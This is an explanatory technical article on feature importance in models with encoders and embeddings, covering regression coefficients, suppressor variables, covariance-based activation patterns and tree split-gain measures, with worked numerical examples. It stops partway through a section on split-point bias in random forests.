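# Feature importance in models with encoders and embeddings: why coefficients and split gains do not describe the raw inputs

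## Raw inputs, encoders and the two kinds of importance measure

Feature importance is a measure of how much one input matters to a predictive model. A bank may want to know how much its credit model depends on an applicant's income, and an epidemiologist may want to know which measurements help to predict a disease. Some methods take the importance from the fitted model itself, for instance from the coefficients of a regression. Others change an input and record how the predictions change. Both kinds of method need a list of inputs to score, and in current practice there are usually two. The first contains the variables as a person would name them. The second contains the numbers that earlier stages of the model compute from those variables and pass to the last stage, and it is often much longer. A score for an item on the second list need not mean anything for an item on the first.

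A model might predict a person's yearly income from age, occupation and a short description of the job. It needs numbers to compute with, so it first converts the occupation and the description into numbers. Age only needs rescaling and remains one number. A lookup table replaces the occupation, one of 15, with six numbers. A language model turns the description into a long list of numbers, which a further step shortens to 30. The model joins all of these into a vector of 37 numbers, and a linear regression or a set of decision trees predicts the income from that vector.

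The sizes are invented but typical. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on an extract from the 1994 US census. The data had 12 columns a person could name, but the forest received 106, including 15 for occupation alone.

### The pipeline

A raw input is a variable as a person would name it before any processing, such as age, occupation or a word in a text. An encoder is any stage that turns raw inputs into numbers for the next stage, and T stands for all the encoders of a model together. Each number in the output T(x) is an encoded coordinate. The head, g, is the final model that predicts from the encoded coordinates. Encoder and head together form the pipeline, a single function of the raw inputs:

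f(x) = g(T(x)).

In the income model x is (age, occupation, description) and T(x) is (z₁, …, z₃₇), where z₁ comes from age, z₂ to z₇ from occupation and z₈ to z₃₇ from the description. A linear head computes

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₇z₃₇.

More generally, if each raw input i has its own encoder with dᵢ outputs, the joined vector has D = d₁ + d₂ + … coordinates. *ShuffleGate* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, uses this setup. The functions f and g give the same prediction for the same person, but f has three arguments and g has 37, so software that inspects only g returns 37 scores.

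The boundary between T and g is partly a convention. A neural network may learn its lookup table and its later layers in one training run, and the analyst then decides to treat the table as the encoder and the layers as the head. The analyst also decides what counts as a raw input. The job description can be one raw input or a dozen, one for each word, depending on what the analyst wants to know.

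### Common encoders

One-hot coding gives each category its own column. A welder has a 1 in the welder column and a 0 in the other 14. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, also describes a version that drops one column. This is because the full set always sums to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear regression without a unique solution. Numbering the occupations from 0 to 14 would take only one column, but many models would then treat the occupations as ordered, which they are not.

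Binning replaces a continuous value with the interval that contains it. Patel represented each bin by its midpoint, which keeps age in one column, while scikit-learn one-hot codes the bins by default, which spreads age over several columns. The analyst can make the intervals equally wide or put the same number of people in each, and the results differ a good deal. With three equally wide bins, Patel's forest received the age 29.2 for everyone younger than 41.3. With three equally full bins, it received 67 for everyone in the top bin, which ran from 44 to 90.

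Target encoding replaces a category with an average of the quantity to be predicted. For an occupation with n people in the training data, the formula in scikit-learn is

S = λ · (mean income in the occupation) + (1 − λ) · (mean income overall), with λ = n / (m + n),

where m is a smoothing constant that pulls small groups towards the overall mean. If 40 welders earn $50,000 on average, the overall mean is $40,000 and m is 10, then λ is 0.8 and every welder becomes the number 48,000. To keep a person's own income out of that person's encoding, the library by default splits the training data into five parts and encodes each part with averages from the other four. The resulting coordinate is already a crude prediction of income, and two occupations with the same smoothed average become indistinguishable to the head.

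A category embedding is a table with one row of numbers per category, which a neural network learns during training. In *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables*, Guo and Berkhahn (2016) pointed out that looking up a row is the same computation as applying a linear layer to one-hot columns. If the one-hot vector u has its 1 in position c, then uW is row c of the weight matrix W. Training tends to place categories with similar effects on the output close together. The designer chooses the number of dimensions, mostly by trial and error, from 1 to one less than the number of categories. Guo and Berkhahn's model of daily sales at the German chain Rossmann used 10 dimensions for 1,115 stores and six for 12 German states.

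Guo and Berkhahn then used the network's learned vectors, in place of integer codes, as inputs to other learners. On randomly split data, the mean absolute percentage error fell from 0.167 to 0.089 for a random forest and from 0.122 to 0.071 for gradient-boosted trees (trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors so far). Gains of that size are a good reason to accept learned vectors even though nobody can say what their coordinates mean. Recommender systems use such vectors on a much larger scale. *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models* (Khazane, Saad-Falco and colleagues, 2026) describes three models at Meta with roughly 420, 560 and 1,010 categorical features, whose embedding tables take up as much as 1.1 terabytes.

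Text encoders map a string of any length to a vector of fixed length. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 real tables that contain both text and numbers, compared 445 pipelines. Many had three stages: an encoder for the strings, a step that shortens the vectors, and a linear, tree-based or neural learner. The largest language models produced up to 4,096 numbers for a single cell, although the typical cell held only about 17 characters. The benchmark cut these vectors to 30 numbers, by default with principal component analysis (PCA), which forms a few weighted sums of the original dimensions that keep as much of their variance as possible. Each of the coordinates z₈ to z₃₇ in the income model is such a sum, over thousands of numbers that may each depend on every word of the description. The best three-stage pipeline in the benchmark predicted better than the models that took raw strings directly.

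An encoder can also take several columns at once. *TabEmbed* (2026) writes out a whole table row as text, such as "The age is 41. The occupation is welder.", and embeds that text, so no block of the resulting vector corresponds to age or occupation alone.

| Raw input | Encoder | Coordinates | Pattern | Can one coordinate mix several raw inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Rescaling, or bin midpoints | 1 | one-to-one | No |
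| Occupation | Target encoding | 1 | one-to-one | No |
| Occupation | One-hot coding | 15 | one-to-many | No |
| Occupation | Category embedding | 6 | one-to-many | No |
| Words of the description | Text encoder, then PCA | 30 | many-to-many | Yes |
| Whole row as text | Text encoder | often hundreds or more | many-to-many | Yes |

The patterns describe which inputs feed which coordinates, not whether the encoding can be reversed. Bin midpoints are one-to-one in this sense, even though a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old can get the same number. The pattern for the text rows depends on the earlier decision about what counts as a raw input. If the whole description is one raw input, its encoder is one-to-many and all 30 coordinates come from that input alone. If each word is a separate raw input, the words share all 30 coordinates.

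### Intrinsic and perturbation-based measures

An intrinsic measure is an importance score that the analyst reads from a fitted model's own parts. An example is the coefficient w₁ on rescaled age in the linear head of the income model. For a tree head, the usual choice is split gain, the total reduction in impurity or loss from all splits on one coordinate. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) classes both, along with neural network weights, as model-specific methods. These scores take almost no extra computation because training has already produced the values they use, but each is in the units of its own model. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that runs many kinds of model on DNA and other nucleotide sequences, therefore compares coefficients, boosting gains and impurity reductions only by how they rank the features.

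A perturbation-based measure changes or removes an input and records what happens to the output or the error. Permutation importance, the best-known example, shuffles one input's values across the examples. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write measures of this kind as

importance of input j = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

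where L is the loss, Y the true outcome, X̃ⱼ the altered version of input j, and X₋ⱼ all the other inputs, which stay as they were. Suppose the income model is wrong by $9,000 on average. An analyst shuffles the occupations among the people in a test set, so that a welder may now count as a nurse, and runs everyone through the pipeline again. If the average error rises to $12,000, the permutation importance of occupation is $3,000. The calculation requires a fitted model, some rows and a measure of error, so *SeqMaestro* can carry it out in the same way for every model it runs.

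The formula does not specify where in the pipeline to make the change, and this matters more than the choice between the two families. Shuffling occupation in the raw table changes z₂ to z₇ together and gives a score for occupation. Shuffling z₄ alone gives a score for z₄, measured on combinations of six numbers that no occupation produces. Patel notes the same problem with one-hot columns, because altering them independently creates people with two occupations or none. Patel therefore kept the one-hot stage inside the pipeline and applied the explanation methods to the 12 original columns. The scikit-learn documentation example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* also shuffles the columns of a passenger table before encoding, so its permutation scores carry names such as "sex" and "pclass" (ticket class). Khazane and colleagues shuffle whole categorical features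 and use the scores to decide which embedding tables they can shrink the most.

Gradient methods fall between the two families. They use the derivative of the output with respect to an input, so they need access to the model's internals, as a coefficient does. But the chain rule can carry the derivative back from the head through any differentiable encoders, and for age it reaches the raw input. It cannot reach a raw occupation or word, because the output has no derivative with respect to a category. The documentation of PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models, illustrates this with diagnosis codes. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a line from a reference input to the actual one, would have to pass from code 0 to code 245 through code 61.25, which does not exist. The method therefore starts at the embedding, the first numerical form of the input. Captum's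 *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on explaining film-review classifiers, then adds the scores over all dimensions of a word's embedding to get one score for the word.

Other authors use "intrinsic" in ways that nearly reverse the meaning given here. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines intrinsic importance as a property of the population that involves no particular algorithm, and *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) keeps that usage. In an online textbook, the chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* applies the word to models simple enough to understand directly, such as short decision trees. The later chapter *Methods Overview* prefers "interpretability by design" for these models.

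### Three questions a score may answer

People often disagree about importance because they are asking different questions. One question is what the fitted model relies on, whether or not that reliance is justified. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls this model reliance and distinguishes it from a popular alternative, refitting the model without a variable and comparing the losses. That comparison involves two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable.

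One may instead ask what carries information about the target in the data. For this purpose the fitted model is only a stand-in for the process that generated the data, as Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, insist. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* defines the quantity of interest as

θ = R(best predictor without the input) − R(best predictor with all inputs),

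where R is the expected loss. No particular fitted model appears in the definition, although estimating θ requires some. Ewald and colleagues add that an input may be informative by itself, or only alongside others. Let Y be 1 when exactly one of two coins lands heads. Either coin alone is useless for predicting Y, and the two together determine it.

The remaining question is what drove a single prediction. The answer is an attribution, which scores an input's part in that output. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who learns after a classifier refuses her a loan that the amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration counted most. An attribution always compares the case with a reference, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the choice of reference is part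 of what the number means. Occupation may get a large attribution for a welder's predicted income when the reference is a surgeon, and a very small one when it is a plumber.

The two kinds of measure can disagree about whether an input has any importance. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. A score that is true to the model gives body mass index zero. A score that follows the correlations in the data gives it some importance, because it varies with waist circumference and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues conclude that a refused loan applicant needs the first kind of score and that a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response is better served by the second, which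 seems right. A model can also rely on a column that contains no information about the target. Ewald and colleagues consider a model that predicts x₁ − x₂ when the two columns are identical and unrelated to the target. The difference is always zero, so using the columns does no harm, but shuffling x₁ raises the model's expected squared error from 1 to 3.

Encoders widen these gaps. In the income model, a job description that mentions "twenty years of experience" reveals something about age. The head may get this information from the text coordinates and leave w₁ close to zero. A reader who takes w₁ as the importance of age will then conclude that income hardly depends on age, even though age is informative in the data. The choice of encoding can also change a variable's importance score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that merging the categories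 of race before training lowered the average attribution to race in every variant tested.

The central question is therefore which scores computed on T(x) also describe x. In the income model, the question is whether any rule can combine 37 scores into three that measure the importance of age, occupation and description. Analysts often use such rules. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, for example, groups the columns of a logistic regression by variable and ranks each variable by the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Whether the result is meaningful depends on what each coefficient measures.

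## What a regression coefficient measures

The simplest case has no encoder. Suppose a linear regression predicts yearly income in dollars from two raw inputs, age and years of schooling:

predicted income = 5,000 + 400 · age + 2,000 · schooling.

The coefficient on age, 400, is the change in the prediction when age rises by one year and schooling stays the same. If two people have equal schooling and one is ten years older, their predictions differ by $4,000, whatever their ages. This difference is exact for the fitted function, but it is not a forecast of what anyone will earn in ten years. It is also not the gap between the average 30-year-old and the average 40-year-old in the data, because those groups may differ in schooling.

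### Units and penalties

Which variable appears to matter more depends on the units. With age and schooling both in years, the coefficient for schooling is 2,000, five times the 400 for age. Measuring age in decades raises its coefficient to 4,000, twice that for schooling, but changes no predictions. The usual remedy is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient then gives the change in the prediction per standard deviation. With standard deviations of 12 years for age and 3 for schooling, the coefficients become 4,800 and 6,000, whatever the original units.

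Standardising makes the units comparable, but it also makes each coefficient depend on how much the feature varies in the sample. In a company whose employees are close in age, with a standard deviation of two years, the same model would have a standardised age coefficient of only 800, even though one more year of age would still add $400.

Scaling has a larger effect in regularised regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the error that the model minimises. The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares. A variable measured in large units needs a large coefficient, so it is penalised more. Converting the coefficients back to the original units does not undo this, because the penalty has already changed the fit. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized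 Regression*, fitted the lasso to four datasets, once after standardising and once after dividing each variable by its largest absolute value, and compared the coefficients in original units. In one dataset, the five variables with the largest coefficients under standardising all had coefficients of zero under the other scaling. In a housing dataset, one coefficient went from −1.4 to −0.78 and another from 0.27 to zero.

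Variables that take only the values 0 and 1 are a particular problem. For uncorrelated inputs and data without noise, Larsson and Wallin's formulas give a standardised 0/1 variable the lasso coefficient

β − λ / (n√(q(1 − q))),

where β is the true coefficient (positive, and large enough not to shrink to zero), λ the strength of the penalty, n the number of rows and q the share of ones. A variable that is 1 in half the rows loses 2λ/n. One that is 1 in 1% of the rows loses about 10λ/n, so of two conditions with the same true effect, the rare one looks less important. Dividing by the variance q(1 − q) instead of the standard deviation removes the difference for the lasso, but the estimates become noisier. For ridge regression, ordinary standardising is enough. One-hot columns are 0/1 variables too, and the column for an uncommon occupation has few ones.

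### Correlated variables

When two inputs are correlated, the coefficient of each reflects only what it adds to the other, and this can reverse its sign. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a linguistic study that relies on many small regressions, gives the formula for two standardised predictors. The one with the weaker correlation to the outcome has the coefficient

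(r_weak − r_strong · r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r_weak and r_strong are the two predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If these are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30, the coefficient is −0.05 / 0.91, or about −0.055. The predictor rises with the outcome, yet its coefficient is negative.

The variance inflation factor, the standard warning sign for correlated predictors, does not detect a sign reversal. It equals 1 / (1 − r₁₂²), or 1.10 in the example, far below the 5 or 10 that usually worries analysts. It depends only on how the predictors relate to each other, but the coefficient's sign also depends on how each predictor relates to the outcome. In the linguistic study, all the factors were between 1.07 and 1.13, yet some regressions were still at risk of a reversal. The study checked them by fitting each predictor alone, which takes little effort and seems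 a sensible habit.

### Suppressor variables

In the extreme case, r_weak is zero and the variable still gets a large coefficient. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate it with two sensors. One picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

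x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The signal and the disturbance are independent, and the model has to recover s. The best linear model subtracts one reading from the other, x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights are (1, −1). Least squares leads to the same answer. The weights must satisfy Cov(x)w = Cov(x, s), where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Written out, this is

(Var(s) + Var(d)) · w₁ + Var(d) · w₂ = Var(s)
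Var(d) · w₁ + Var(d) · w₂ = 0.

The lower equation gives w₂ = −w₁, and the upper one then gives w₁ = 1.

The two weights are equally large, although x₂ contains no information about s. If the disturbance has four times the variance of the signal, x₁ alone explains 20% of the variance of s, while x₁ and x₂ together explain all of it. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise in another variable.

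The weight of −1 is correct because a coefficient describes what happens while the other inputs stay the same. If x₁ stays at 10 and d rises, s must fall by the same amount. *cc-Shapley* (2026) applies the language of causal diagrams to suppressors. In those terms, x₁ is a collider, a variable that two independent causes both influence, and holding a collider fixed makes its causes dependent on each other. The −1 does not describe how x₂ and s are related in the data as a whole.

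A suppressor can also have a larger weight than the informative variable. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes that differ in their average value of x₁ but not of x₂, with correlated noise in the two variables. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice as much weight as x₁, so ranking the inputs by weight would put x₂ first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

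The same problem can arise outside brain recordings. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women. If the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a good model will subtract the sex-specific level, which puts a weight on sex. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

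### The covariance correction

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a simple correction, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

a = Cov(x)w.

They call the result an activation pattern. In the two-sensor example its entries are

a₁ = (Var(s) + Var(d)) · 1 + Var(d) · (−1) = Var(s)
a₂ = Var(d) · 1 + Var(d) · (−1) = 0,

so the pattern is (Var(s), 0) and the suppressor gets nothing. Each entry is the covariance of one input with the model's output. The general version of the formula also divides by the variance of the output, here Var(s), which gives (1, 0). These are exactly the amounts of s that went into x₁ and x₂.

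The weights and the pattern are compatible because they describe different things. The weights show that the model uses both sensors equally, while the pattern shows that only the first carries the signal. Haufe and colleagues compare an engineer who builds a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient with a surgeon who has to decide where to cut. The engineer should keep the second sensor because it makes the reading more accurate. A surgeon who relied on the weights might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question.

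If the inputs are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is Var(xⱼ) · wⱼ, so if they are also standardised, the pattern equals the weights. When the target is the difference of two independent inputs, x₁ − x₂, the best weights are (1, −1), as in the sensor example, but here both inputs carry information about the target. Only the covariances distinguish the two cases.

For ordinary least squares, the corrected pattern Cov(x)w equals the covariance of each input with the target, which anyone could compute without fitting a model. It therefore describes the data one variable at a time and contains no information about how the model combines its inputs. For other linear models, the pattern is each input's covariance with the model's output instead of the target, so a poor model produces a misleading pattern.

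### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor

A linear model's gradient is its weight vector, so gradient methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how far it extends across popular methods. They took a two-class task in which x₁ carries information about the class and x₂ only shares noise with x₁, wrote down the best possible classifier, and derived formulas for each method's output.

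Most methods of the time gave the suppressor a non-zero score. These included permutation importance, partial dependence plots, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that flips a decision), LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) and SHAP (which divides a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory). Permutation importance, for example, shuffles x₂ in the two-sensor example, which raises the squared error from zero to 2 · Var(d).

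Four methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero: the activation pattern, M-plots, the feature importance ranking measure, and a Shapley calculation that divides up the explained variance using the weights of the full model. M-plots and the feature importance ranking measure are both built on the model's average output among examples that share a value of the input. All four methods account for how the inputs vary together in the data, but that is not sufficient for a score of zero. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

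These formulas cover a linear classifier with two inputs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first approximates the model near one example with a linear model, usually using LIME. It then applies the covariance correction to those local weights, giving nearby training examples more influence.

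Their small example has two signals, s and t, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = t − d, x₃ = d.

The class depends on whether s and t have the same sign, and the ideal model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s · t. Its gradient is (t, s, s − t), so the suppressor x₃ gets a nonzero weight almost everywhere. The correction replaces that weight with the covariance of x₃ and the local linear output, which is Var(d) · (t − s + s − t) = 0. This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the correction changes little, so the result depends on the neighbourhood's size.

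The main test used 40,000 synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which small block shapes determined the class. Depending on the task, the shapes stood in fixed places, changed sign in combination, or moved and rotated. The background was either independent or smoothed noise, and smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors. Because the shapes' positions were known, Gjølbye and colleagues could measure how far each method's scores lay from the right pixels. PatternLocal did clearly better than the other explanation methods on the two harder tasks. But when the shapes moved against smoothed noise, two edge detectors that ignore the model did as well or better.

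A second test used 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. Here PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of the image instead of pixels.

| Method | Distance from lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 only | Share of score outside lesions, all | Share outside, above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

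With all scores included, PatternLocal was worse than every gradient method. It had the smallest distance only when scores of 0.9 or below were removed, and even then most of its score fell outside the lesions. PatternLocal and LIME were also tuned to minimise the distance to the true pixels on validation images, which a user with real scans would not have. The evidence that the correction helps with non-linear models is therefore good for the synthetic shapes but rather weak for the scans.

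### Whether a model uses a suppressor

One objection to calling these scores false positives is that the model does use the suppressor, x₂. Removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method that scores x₂ as important is correct.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) reply in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that "use" is ambiguous here. In the two-sensor example, the model's output is s, which is statistically independent of x₂. The weight on x₂ makes the output independent of the disturbance. They apply the point to a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from some other input. The weight is compatible with both, and the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator.

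Both sides seem right, but about different changes. If someone edits x₂ in the data table and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes, which supports the objection. If the disturbance changes, both sensors change with it and the output stays the same. The first case applies to an applicant who can alter one field on a form, while a scientist studying the world is usually dealing with the second.

The critics' standard is also open to question. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By that rule, neither coin matters in Ewald and colleagues' example, where the coins predict the outcome only together. Nor do x₁ and x₂ matter in PatternLocal's small example, because each alone is independent of the class, as the suppressor is. Testing features one at a time excludes suppressors, but it also excludes inputs that are informative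 only in combination.

### Equally accurate models with different coefficients

When many inputs are correlated, many models usually predict about equally well. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions with a ridge penalty to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. The models' mean accuracy was 98.4%, and it differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly penalised models.

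Their most important genes differed much more. The average rankings at the two ends of the range shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, but never for the weakly penalised ones. CCK was in the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 2 splits and for the weakly penalised ones in 87. Bensmail ranked genes by LIME and SHAP scores rather than by the raw coefficients. But the models in each split were trained on the same patients and explained using the same 200 test cases, so apart from some random variation in LIME, only the coefficients could make the rankings differ.

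Bensmail then simulated researchers who average their rankings over a range of penalties and choose ten genes for further study. Centring that range on weak instead of strong penalties changed mean accuracy by 0.06 points. The shortlists from the two ranges, which excluded the 25 genes that both kinds of model reliably picked, had only 2.4 genes in common on average.

The two-sensor example suggests one reason why the penalty matters so much. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to that of x₁ is

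w₂ / w₁ = −Var(d) / (Var(d) + λ).

Without a penalty the ratio is −1, and it approaches zero as λ grows. A strong penalty therefore moves the weights towards the activation pattern, but makes the model somewhat less accurate in this example. Bensmail's results are consistent with this, though the study did not test it. Of the twelve genes most typical of strongly penalised models, ten differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction in most of the 30 tissue sites examined. Only five of the twelve genes typical of weakly penalised models did.

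### Coefficients on raw inputs

When a variable is a raw input, its coefficient is the amount the model's prediction changes if that field increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. This is enough to check whether a pricing formula follows its specification, or to tell an applicant how a different entry would have changed the prediction. A coefficient on a simply rescaled input can be converted back to the original units. In the income model, z₁ is age minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. Dividing w₁ by that standard deviation gives dollars per year of age, provided that no other coordinate depends on age.

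The claim is only useful if the other inputs can stay the same. In a model with both age and age squared, age has no separate effect, because one cannot change without the other. The coefficient alone also does not establish that age is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may need age to determine whether a reading is high for that person. To claim that the coefficient describes more than the formula, an analyst needs at least the variable's own association with the target and some evidence that the coefficient stays similar with a different penalty or sample.

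A regression coefficient can be interpreted only if one unit of the variable has a meaning, as a year of age does but a unit along one dimension of an embedding does not.

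## What a tree's split gain measures

Units hardly matter to a decision tree. A tree splits data by whether a value is above or below a threshold, so it separates people in the same way whether their ages are in years, decades or on a logarithmic scale. Scornet (2020) points out in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that the usual importance score for trees keeps this advantage over regression coefficients. But the score also depends on how many different ways a variable can divide the data, and encoders change that number.

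### Choosing a split

A regression tree starts with all n training examples in one node. The algorithm tries every threshold on every variable and splits the node at the threshold that makes the outcomes within each side most alike. It then splits each new node the same way until a stopping rule applies or all the examples in the node have the same outcome. The final nodes are called leaves, and the prediction for a new example is the average training outcome in its leaf.

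To compare splits, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a node is, called its impurity. For a numerical outcome this is the variance. For two classes it is usually the Gini index, which is twice the variance of a 0/1 outcome. If a split divides node t into a left part L and a right part R, the impurity decrease is

ΔI(t) = I(t) − (n_L / n_t) · I(L) − (n_R / n_t) · I(R),

where I is the impurity and n_t, n_L and n_R are the numbers of examples. Take four people:

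| Age | Trade certificate | Income ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No | 30 |
| 35 | Yes | 40 |
| 45 | No | 60 |
| 55 | Yes | 70 |

The mean income is 50 and the variance is (400 + 100 + 100 + 400) / 4 = 250. Splitting at age 40 leaves two pairs, each with a variance of 25, so the decrease is 250 − 25 = 225. Splitting at 30 or at 50 gives a decrease of 133. The certificate allows only one split, which leaves a variance of 225 on each side, so the decrease is 25. The tree therefore splits at age 40.

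The mean decrease in impurity (MDI) of variable j adds up the decreases from all splits on j, weights each by the share of examples in the node, and averages over the trees of the forest:

MDI(j) = average over trees of Σ (n_t / n) · ΔI(t), summed over the nodes t that split on j.

Age has an MDI of 225 so far. Either age or the certificate can separate each remaining pair, with a decrease of 25. If the tree uses age for both pairs, age has an MDI of 225 + ½ · 25 + ½ · 25 = 250 and the certificate has an MDI of 0. If it uses the certificate for both, the scores are 225 for age and 25 for the certificate. Both trees fit the four incomes perfectly.

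### Gain in boosted trees

In gradient boosting, the score for a split is how much it lowers the loss of the predictions so far. XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, takes the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to each example's current prediction. With G and H as the sums of these derivatives on each side of a split,

gain = ½ · [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ,

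where λ penalises large leaf values and γ is a fixed charge for each split. Suppose the current prediction for all four people is 50 and the loss is half the squared error. The first derivatives are then 20, 10, −10 and −20, and the second derivatives are all 1. For the split at age 40, G_L is 30, G_R is −30 and both H values are 2. Without penalties the gain is ½ · (450 + 450) = 450, which is the variance decrease of 225 times n/2. With λ = 1 it falls to 300.

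Some software instead reports the split count, which is the number of times the trees split on a variable. In the tree that used the certificate for both pairs, the certificate has two splits and age has one, although age accounts for 90% of the decrease. XGBoost offers the total gain, the average gain per split and the split count as separate options, and these measures can rank the same variables differently.

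### What the scores add up to

When the decreases are summed over a tree, the impurity of every intermediate node cancels out, leaving only the impurity at the top and in the leaves. Scornet uses this to show that the MDIs of all variables add up to the variance of the outcome minus the tree's mean squared error on the training data. Divided by the variance, this total is the tree's R², the share of variance it explains. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025) proved in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* that a single variable's MDI, divided by the variance, is the training R² of the predictions that use only the splits on that variable.

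These shares have a clear meaning in one favourable case. Scornet proves that each variable's MDI approaches the variance of its effect if the outcome is a sum of separate effects of independent variables, plus noise, and the trees are deep but stop splitting well before their leaves hold single examples. For a linear relationship, this variance is the square of the standardised coefficient. In the earlier regression, the standardised coefficients of 4,800 for age and 6,000 for schooling would correspond to 39% and 61% of the total MDI if age and schooling were independent.

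Split gain is harder to interpret when variables interact. Let Y = 4 · X₁ · X₂, with both variables uniform between 0 and 1. The two variables have identical roles, so the tree can start with either. If it splits X₁ at one half and then X₂ at one half on both sides, Scornet's formulas give X₁ a score of 0.25 and X₂ a score of 0.31. Starting with X₂ reverses the scores but produces the same four regions. Averaging over many trees evens out this difference, but a ranking from a single tree is not very reliable.

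A tree that grows until every leaf is pure has a training error of zero. Its MDIs therefore add up to the whole variance of the outcome, including noise, which is wrongly attributed to the variables. Scornet concludes that nobody should compute MDI from fully grown trees. However, random forests normally consist of such trees, and scikit-learn grows them this way by default.

### The advantage of having many split points

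At a node with n examples, a continuous variable has n − 1 possible splits and a binary variable has one. A categorical variable with K levels has at most 2^(K−1) − 1, one for each way to divide its levels into two groups. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and the best of many useless splits often looks good by chance.

The scikit-learn example with the Titanic passenger data shows the effect by adding two random columns, a number that differs for every passenger and a category with three values. The forest classified every training passenger correctly but only 81% of those in the test set. MDI ranked the random number among the most important features, far above the random category. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) adds that the bias also affects other variables, because an overestimated variable is chosen for more splits and leaves less impurity for the rest to reduce.

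Li and Melikechi (2026) proved this long-standing observation in *Just Add Noise*, starting with the case where the outcome is unrelated to every variable. In this case, a split on a binary variable reduces the variance by about 1/n of its value on average. The best split on a continuous variable reduces it by a multiple of 1/n that grows slowly but without limit as n increases. The probability that the first split uses a continuous variable therefore approaches one. In trees of limited depth that split only nodes with at least a fixed share of the data, the combined MDI share of the categorical variables approaches zero.

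Their other main theorem concerns variables that do matter. Let

Y = f(X) + g(Z) + ε,

where X is continuous, Z is binary, ε is noise with variance σ², and all three are independent. Suppose also that splitting on Z removes more variance than any single split on X could. In fully grown trees, as n increases,

MDI(Z) → Var(g(Z)) and MDI(X) → Var(f(X)) + σ².

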